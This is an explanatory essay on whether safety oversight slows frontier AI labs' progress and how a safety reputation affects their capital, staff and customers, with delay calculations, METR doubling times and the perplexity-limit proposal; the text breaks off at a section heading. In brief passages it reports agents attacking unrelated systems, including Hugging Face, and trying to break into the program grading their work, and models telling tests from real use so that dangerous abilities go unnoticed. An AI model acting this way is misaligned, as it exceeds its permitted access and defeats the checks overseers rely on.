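# Does safety oversight slow AI progress, and does a reputation for safety help or hurt a lab's resources?

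## The labs, their overseers and the two disputes

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Some of them say that a main reason they exist is to reduce severe AI risks, such as people using AI to build biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control. People who study, fund or regulate these safety-focused labs disagree about two questions. The first is whether safety oversight slows capability progress, meaning growth in what the best AI models can do. Safety oversight is any procedure, body or law that can check, delay, restrict or stop the training or release of a model on safety grounds. The second question is whether a lab gains or loses customers, public support, staff and capital by having a reputation for safety.

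### How a lab makes a frontier model

Engineers train an AI model on examples rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages, which overlap in practice. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of its internal connections. The result is a base model with broad information but no particular use. In post-training, the lab refines the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Human raters judge some of these outputs; for mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. The lab alternates between post-training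 and testing until it is satisfied with the results. Engineers then combine the model with filters, web access and other software to make a product. The lab deploys the product to its own staff, to chosen customers or to the public, and continues to monitor and update it.

Oversight can intervene at any of these stages, and how much it slows a lab depends on the stage. A lab that withholds a finished model from the public can still use it for its own research, whereas delaying pre-training leaves even its researchers without a new model. This difference has grown as labs have come to use their models for research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research.

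All this takes a great deal of money. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the labs need more chips for experiments, serving customers and the next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and has commitments of roughly $800 billion to pay for computing power. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal almost twelve years of sales. No independent lab can fund such a programme out of earlier profits. The labs also bid against one another for staff, since few people have run training at this scale.

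Developers behind the frontier can spend less by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because someone has to build the stronger model first. A lab that wants to lead needs outside capital or a rich parent company.

### Who can check, delay or stop a model

Most oversight happens inside the lab, where staff test a model and managers decide whether to release it. In February 2019 OpenAI judged a language model called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and released it in stages over the rest of the year, as described in the blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Bengio and colleagues report that six years later several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices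 develop biological weapons. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability that is noticed only after release.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy that sets out these decisions in advance. If tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the lab must have specified protections in place before it goes further. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the original version, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if more powerful models outpaced the safeguards, a passage quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. One critic recalls employees telling him that the policy "binds them to a mast". But a lab can rewrite its own framework, and Anthropic dropped the binding commitment when investors valued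 the company at $380 billion. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* sets the dates side by side but expressly declines to claim that the valuation caused the change.

The board of directors oversees the managers and appoints the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced its governance arrangements, it argued that these powers all push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. To counter this, it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit board also didn't answer to investors. It dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days.

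Outside evaluators examine a lab's models and practices without working for it. One of them, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). METR can publish such findings but cannot stop a release.

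Governments can impose legal duties on labs, though most risk management remains voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it law. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Officials can also intervene in individual cases. Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, relays a CNBC report that an export restriction made Anthropic halt its activities for two weeks, after which it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants more laws that are planned in advance. He argues that whether humans lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers will hold it back, by choice or under compulsion, when they see signs of trouble.

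Different kinds of safety work affect a lab's speed differently. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely; "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development is; and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint slows a lab on purpose, while evaluation slows it as a side effect of using time and computing power. Safety progress also uses resources, but it could let a lab go ahead sooner by reducing the need to wait.

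### The labs and their legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its stated aim was for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, free of any duty to earn a return. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It has since become one of the largest commercial AI companies.

Anthropic's seven founders all left OpenAI to build a company that put safety more clearly first. People worried about AI risk encouraged engineers to apply there, and wealthy supporters of the cause invested early. Five years later, according to Huamani, Anthropic made the biggest public stock offering ever and ended its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

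Safe Superintelligence is the purest case of the three. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started it in 2024 with two partners. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI system far more capable than people, to avoid commercial pressure to hurry. Investors put in $1 billion within a few months. The company had no product to judge, so investors were betting on the founders, and it is hard to tell how much Sutskever's fame as a researcher attracted them and how much the safety mission did.

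OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It adds that directors must also weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show how an ordinary company differs. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that, in the view of the law professor Stavros Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered whether he would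 be a good owner.

The public benefit corporation form mainly gives directors latitude. Anthropic conceded when it announced its trust that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides the shareholders, and the experts Ortutay interviewed see wide leeway in how a company measures its benefit to society. She writes that shareholders generally do not favour the arrangement because it shifts power from them to the board. The few public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than the AI labs.

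Much of the recent evidence comes from a prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, usually on a form called an S-1. It describes the company's finances, its control structure and the risks it sees. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) explains that these risks are normally matters such as competition and the development of talent. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and gave about 90 of roughly 300 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have a legal motive to list everything that might go wrong, so that disappointed shareholders cannot later accuse them of hiding risks. A warning in a prospectus is therefore good evidence that the company considers a danger possible, but poor evidence of how likely or how large it is.

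### The two claims and what connects them

Safety oversight slows capability progress if the best models, of one lab or of the whole field, would have gained their abilities sooner with less oversight. Opponents of regulation typically believe that it does and see this as a drawback. Kitson reports a common version of this view, that White House restrictions on American developers may give Chinese competitors an advantage. Anthropic similarly warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with its competitors', according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Many advocates of caution agree that oversight slows progress and welcome the effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models",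 which assumes that restraint can slow progress.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute, Martin thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even when rival chief executives ask for one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will let evaluators in but will not slow down alone, and wants the remaining limits to bind everyone. Other sceptics question whether safety work reduces a model's abilities at all, since training a model to do what people want also makes it more useful.

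Some people claim that a reputation for safety leaves a lab with fewer resources than it would otherwise have. Investors wary of a board that may put something above returns tend to believe this, as do people who look at Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. Anthropic would not let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. According to Nolan, Anthropic has warned shareholders that the conflict could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protections in their contracts.

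Anthropic's leaders hold the contrary view, that a reputation for safety helps the company commercially. Amodei describes its aim as showing that "it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially", so that AI companies compete on safety in what he calls a race to the top. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics agree with him about the commercial effect. Huamani writes that they accuse the company of dwelling on catastrophe while presenting itself as the logical solution, a tactic that would be pointless if it won no customers. Both views could be right about different resources, since a refusal that loses a lab a government contract may also help it recruit.

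The two claims are connected because capital buys computing power. When Anthropic announced its trust, it said that effective safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps pay for them. A lab that raises more money because people trust it may end up faster despite its caution. In a hypothetical example, oversight takes a tenth of a lab's working time, while its reputation brings in a quarter more computing power. If progress is proportional to computing power, the lab moves at 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13 times the speed of an identical lab with neither the oversight nor the reputation. If progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, the lab moves at 0.9 × 1.12, or only about 1.01 times that speed. The net effect therefore depends on how much time oversight takes, how many resources reputation brings or loses, and how much capability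 increases with resources.

The effect on the whole field also depends on where the money comes from. Money moved from a less careful lab leaves total investment in AI unchanged, but money from investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI increases it. In that case, a cautious lab's good reputation speeds up progress across the field, including at rivals that have to keep up.

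## What "slowing down" means and how it could be measured

People who say that oversight slows a lab may mean that the lab releases models later, starts training them later, improves them more slowly, or never builds one that passes a certain level of ability. A lab can slow down in one of these senses but not the others.

### Four senses of slowing

Suppose a lab finishes a model in March but doesn't sell it until May because staff spend two months testing it. Customers get the model two months late, but the lab's researchers have had it since March, so work on the next model can stay on schedule. The late release affects research only indirectly, through lost sales that could have paid for chips.

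Delaying the start of training harms research more. Suppose the lab has chips ready on 1 June but doesn't begin pre-training until 13 July, because it first wants better protection against theft of the weights. Unless staff make up the time, the new model and those that build on it arrive six weeks late, even for the lab's own researchers. Anthropic has reported a delay of this kind that lasted more than a month.

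A lower rate of progress is harder to notice. If the lab permanently moves a tenth of its researchers from capability work to safety work, its launch dates may not visibly slip. But each new model is slightly weaker than it would have been, and the shortfall keeps growing.

Oversight can also lower the level that models eventually reach. If a treaty banned models above some level of ability, a lab far below that ceiling could work at full speed, and measurements of its progress would show no slowing until it reached the ceiling and stopped. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want labs to have safeguards in place before each step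 up. This makes their proposal closer to a series of delays than to a permanent ceiling.

Outsiders mostly see released models, which can trail a lab's research by months. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, so anyone who judged the company's research by its products would have underestimated its progress. The gap does not show that oversight delayed these models, since a lab also needs time to turn a model into a product.

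One lab's pace can also differ from the field's. Suppose lab A is three months ahead of lab B and delays its next model by six weeks. A's model is still the first of its kind, so the frontier advances six weeks late. If A is only two weeks ahead, B releases a comparable model two weeks after A would have, so the frontier advances two weeks late. If A is behind B, A's delay doesn't affect the frontier. If rivals keep to their own pace, a delay at one lab sets the frontier back by the delay or the lab's lead, whichever is shorter. But rivals may speed up or slow down in response.

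### A single delay compared with a lasting diversion

If a lab's capability doubles every T months, and the lab stops for D months and then resumes at its old growth rate, its capability at any later date will be 2^(−D/T) of what it would have been without the delay. For a delay of six weeks and a doubling time of four months, this is about 79%. The ratio stays at 79% indefinitely because the growth rate is unchanged.

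A lab might instead never stop but permanently move 10% of its researchers to other work. If its rate of progress varies with the square root of the number of researchers, growth slows by about 5% (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After a year the lab is about 10% below the level it would have reached, a smaller loss than the 21% from the delay. But the loss keeps growing, and after roughly 27 months it exceeds the loss from the delay.

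A lab working at 94.9% of its normal pace is 19 days behind after one year and 37 days behind after two. After 27 months it is 42 days behind, the same as the lab that waited six weeks. The doubling time does not affect when the two delays become equal, only how much capability each day of delay represents.

The usual source for the doubling time is METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives models and people the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates each model's success rate to the time people took. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) extended the test to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. It put the doubling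 time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

| Doubling time | Level after a six-week delay | Level after a year with 10% fewer researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 86% | 94% |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 80% | 91% |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 72% | 86% |

The four-month figure is thus close to the trend since 2023, and the more recent trend makes both losses larger. These doubling times seem fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling times moved by less than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for strong models. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its researchers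 wrote in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult.

A model with 79% of another's time horizon does not necessarily have 79% of its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Using another scale of ability would change the percentages in the table but not a lag of six weeks.

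AI may also improve at a different rate on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If usefulness at work doubles more slowly than performance on tests, a six-week delay sets a lab back less than the table suggests.

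How the rate of discovery depends on labour matters at least as much as the doubling time. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important for finding better algorithms. If computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery then varies with the square root of labour. But labs also improve capabilities by training their models with more computing power. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, which implies that they normally contribute between half and two thirds of it. On those figures, losing a tenth of its researchers slows a lab by only about 3%, and it takes 40 to 54 months for this to set the lab back more than the six-week delay does.

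The calculation also assumes constant growth, but METR found that Anthropic's pace had recently about doubled. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, a lab that is still six weeks behind has 62% of the level it would otherwise have had, rather than 79%.

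Diminishing returns, by contrast, limit how far a lab falls behind. Cotra expects each improvement to take more work than the last, so a lab needs ever more labour and chips to keep up its pace. Suppose a lab's staff and computing power both double every year. With 10% fewer researchers, its research effort is about 5% lower, equal to what it would otherwise have had four weeks earlier. Its lag then levels off at around four weeks and never reaches six. The lag from a single delay would also shrink, because the lab keeps adding staff and chips while it waits.

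### Catching up after a pause

A lab can recover some of what it loses in a pause. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use the word "overhang" for progress that builds up unused. If labs may not train stronger models but researchers keep finding better algorithms, the algorithms pile up. A lab can also move computing power from capability research to safety and later move it back, or hold finished models off the market and then release them all at once. When the restriction ends, the lab could therefore progress very fast for a while and return close to its original trend. Someone could also leak or steal the unused algorithms, in which case one lab's pause would speed up others.

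The calculation can also include catch-up. A lab that recovers half of a six-week delay is still three weeks behind, which puts it at 89% of the level it would have had, given a four-month doubling time. A lab that recovers the full delay reaches 100%, but its customers or researchers will have gone without the better model in the meantime.

Labs may not catch up fully, for several reasons. A lab cannot save an idle chip's unused hours for later. It can only accumulate more chips, which are now scarce. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* traces the AI boom to untapped potential that existed before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, including an already enormous semiconductor industry, but a shortage has followed, as its title indicates. A lab short of chips would probably use any free ones to serve customers rather than keep them for a later burst.

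Ideas are easier to store than computing time, but researchers often need a large training run to find out whether an idea works at full scale. They also increasingly depend on the latest model to come up with ideas. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Even if this is a large exaggeration, a lab that goes six weeks without its next model probably finds fewer improvements in that time, so it has fewer to help it catch up afterward.

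Larsen and colleagues model these effects rather than observing them at a lab. They think a pause can be worthwhile despite the overhang, because the later burst does harm only if it outweighs the time gained, and because governments or labs might lift the restriction gradually or keep it. The long-run slowdown therefore depends on how the pause ends as well as how long it lasts.

### No lab exists in two versions

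Every figure so far compares a lab with what it would have been without the delay or the diversion, which nobody can observe. Anthropic, for example, has a safety framework, a trust and many staff who joined because of them, and there is no version of Anthropic without these to compare it with.

Comparing a lab before and after it adopts a safety measure can't isolate the measure's effect, because too many other things change at the same time. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's models improved in pre-training about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before. If OpenAI had happened to introduce a strict review that month, a naive comparison would attribute the acceleration to the review. Similarly, Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 does not rule out a slowdown from oversight, since progress might have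 been faster still with less oversight.

Small effects are also hard to detect. If a lab lost 5% of its pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to 138. METR's confidence interval for that doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so present measurements would not reveal the difference even with a perfect comparison lab. Yet a 5% loss that lasts for years is large enough to matter commercially.

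Comparing labs is no easier, because they differ in money, staff and computing power as well as in caution. A comfortable lead may also be what lets a lab do more testing, which would make oversight look harmless or even helpful. A lab's own account is better informed in one respect, because its managers know how many days a training run waited for a safety check. But they still have to guess whether the data, code and chips would otherwise have been ready, and a company may have reasons to exaggerate its sacrifice or play it down.

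Sudden orders from outside provide somewhat better evidence, because the lab cannot pick a convenient time to stop. For example, an export restriction reportedly made Anthropic halt its activities for two weeks. A lab could learn more by randomly assigning an extra safety review to some of its projects and comparing how long projects take with and without it. Even this would miss much of the effect of oversight, since a strict policy can also change which projects staff propose.

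### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In late 2026 the two leading labs began to discuss publicly how to measure progress, with the aim of limiting it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower values are better. Engineers split the text into N short pieces called tokens and record the probability p the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is −(1/N) Σ log p, the average over all tokens, which researchers also call the pre-training loss. A model that always split its probability evenly between two tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 2. The measurement uses the base model, before post-training.

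Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, labs would set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. The delay would have no fixed length, since it would end when safety research reached that standard.

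Perplexity is attractive partly because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing power. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. A limit on training computation at that level would not have affected most of them.

But perplexity misses everything that happens after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over part of that period, however, METR's estimate of the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. Mowshowitz also notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs, because labs split text into tokens differently and train on different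 data.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's loss curve in return and offering to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes the difference largely to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage labs to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

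Labs might also game a limit. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a lab could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, with an independent body to judge compliance, because labs could later amend a flawed standard and add limits on algorithms and post-training.

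In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a perplexity limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models (confidence interval 35% to 75%). A limit could therefore at most roughly halve the pace of progress. At that pace, a lab would fall six weeks behind in about three months, compared with 27 months for the lab that moved a tenth of its researchers. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly once a limit leaves post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to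 improve them.

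## What oversight costs a lab in time, staff and computing power

People who think that oversight slows a lab usually rely on an argument with three premises:

1. Oversight uses calendar time, researchers and computing power.
2. Labs need the same time, researchers and computing power to improve their models.
3. Nothing a lab gains from oversight makes up for the loss.

If all of these are true, oversight slows a lab's progress. Almost nobody denies that oversight uses some resources, but people disagree about how much it uses, whether the lab would otherwise have used those resources to build better models, and whether it gets any of them back. Labs have delayed or restricted enough models that the argument can be checked against real cases, although most accounts of these delays come from the labs' own executives.

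### Delays after a model is finished

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 kept a finished model from the public for most of a year while its own researchers could use it. Anthropic also delayed releasing the first version of Claude, at a much worse time for sales. Its CEO described the decision in March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic had a model it could have released shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but it waited roughly six months because the technology was so new that staff weren't sure how safe it was, and because the company didn't want to set off a race between labs. Amodei thinks Anthropic arguably had the chance to take ChatGPT's place, and that waiting "had real commercial consequences".

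Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, but without the delay it might have appeared in about September 2022. Anthropic's customers waited six months, but the public waited only about eleven weeks for a chatbot of this kind, until ChatGPT appeared. The race that Anthropic had hoped not to start began before Claude's release. The company's researchers had access to the model throughout, so the delay mostly reduced sales, which left less money for chips. That mattered more in 2022 than it would now, because Anthropic was a young company with nothing else to sell.

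OpenAI took about as long over GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer and better aligned. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. The work in those months also improved the product for customers, for example by making its answers more accurate, so oversight explains only part of the wait. OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between labs. They expected that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI went ahead with the release.

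In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, instead of delaying its release for everyone. According to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), the company gave the model to around 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws in software. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws to exploit. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release models of this class broadly.

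This restriction had no fixed length, and it may not have slowed research. Serving a model to millions of customers takes many chips, and a lab that serves only 50 partners can use those chips for experiments. Rivals also cannot distil a model without access to it. However, Anthropic gave up sales that could have paid for more chips later. In all these cases oversight took calendar time, as the argument assumes, but it delayed sales of the model while research could continue.

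### Delays to training

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded their work. A pause in training delays research as well as sales. With a doubling time of four months, losing two weeks leaves a lab at about 92% of the level it would otherwise have reached. The export restriction that reportedly halted Anthropic's activities in 2026 also lasted two weeks, but the government imposed that delay.

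Anthropic's delay in late 2026 was longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He explains, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Staff would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

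The six-week delay that Amodei announced applies to the start of Anthropic's pre-training, which sets a lab back more than a late release does. News coverage did not always make this clear. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Customers notice nothing at first because, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the delay does not affect the models already on sale.

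Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such a delay could use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models.

Some readers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some new models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. This suspicion has some support, since 机器之心 described a strong internal model from November that Anthropic had not yet released. If the company moved its chips from pre-training to improving that model, research lost less than six weeks. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought that a fake pause would be hard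 to hide after such a public announcement, because someone inside would expose it. Anthropic's staff have shown that they will speak out. Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety concerns, addressed a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A completely fake pause therefore seems unlikely, but employees would have less reason to object if the delay was real and just set research back less than the announcement suggested.

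A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He gave no source, and the delay he described is much longer than the two-week pause in the summer.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also said it would test a 14-day wait before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require such a wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. This is almost the reverse of the restriction on Mythos Preview, since a delayed release still lets a lab use the model for its own research.

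A 14-day wait sets a lab back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model equals 11.7 days with the new one, so the lab loses 2.3 days. With a 90-day wait, it loses 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, the losses are 7 days and 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model helps only a little more than the last, but much more when models start to improve one another quickly, which is the situation it is meant for.

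How much progress a lab loses also depends on how often it produces a significantly more powerful model. If it produces three a year and each would double its researchers' speed, the lab loses 135 days of progress a year under the 90-day rule. Anthropic's trial will give little evidence about such a law, because a lab can fill two weeks with other work much more easily than three months.

### Staff moved to safety work

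In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. According to Nolan, most came from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models) teams, and they will do the new work indefinitely. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This is unusually direct evidence that safety work uses people who would otherwise improve capabilities.

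Transferring 100 people out of the teams that build Anthropic's models would remove a tenth of their staff if the teams had 1,000 members, or a twentieth if they had 2,000. Under Cotra's simple model of AI research, losing a tenth would slow Anthropic by about 3%, and losing a twentieth by about 1.5%.

That calculation treats all researchers as equally useful, so it probably understates the loss. Few people have run training at the largest scale, and a lab can't quickly replace the judgment of a senior leader who moves. AI could reduce the loss by doing more of the routine work, but it could also increase it if one experienced researcher now directs many agents, because the lab then loses more capability work when that person leaves the team.

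The transfers have no end date and could eventually set Anthropic back further than the six-week delay that made the headlines. Some of the people involved may also do work that makes later models more capable, which would reduce the loss.

### How much of a lab's resources go to safety

The share of its resources that a lab gives to safety limits how much it could speed up by cutting safety work. If a lab uses 5% of its researchers and 5% of its computing power for safety, moving them to capabilities research would speed that research up by only about 5%, or less if extra researchers and chips brought diminishing returns.

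Labs rarely publish what share of their resources goes to oversight, and a safety team may not receive what a lab publicly promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment. The team was to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved it less than a year later. *Fortune* reported at the time that the team had never received the promised share, and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on resigning that it had struggled to get computing power.

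Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have given the team well under a fifth of its resources, because the 20% applied only to chips secured by July 2023 and the company has since bought many more. Suppose a lab gave a team a fifth of its 2023 computing power in equal parts over four years, or 5% of the 2023 amount each year, while its total doubled every year. In the fourth year, the lab would have eight times its original computing power, and the team's part would be about 0.6% of the total.

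Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. One of the company's safety teams studies interpretability, which means looking inside a model to understand its behavior. In a CFR interview, he said that this work had no commercial value for about its first four years, and that Anthropic kept a team on it throughout despite fierce competition. Chris Olah, the co-founder who started that field of research, could presumably have worked on something more profitable. This is a real loss of staff time, though a single team is a small part of a large lab.

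Oversight can delay a lab's work even when it uses a small share of the lab's resources. A few security engineers can hold up a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips if the lab won't start until they finish. Anthropic's six-week delay would hardly show up in its safety budget. Spending figures therefore understate the delay caused by any rule that lets a small team stop a large one. Ordinary safety research runs alongside capability work without stopping it, so its small share of resources means it can't be slowing the labs much.

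### Why a late model is expensive

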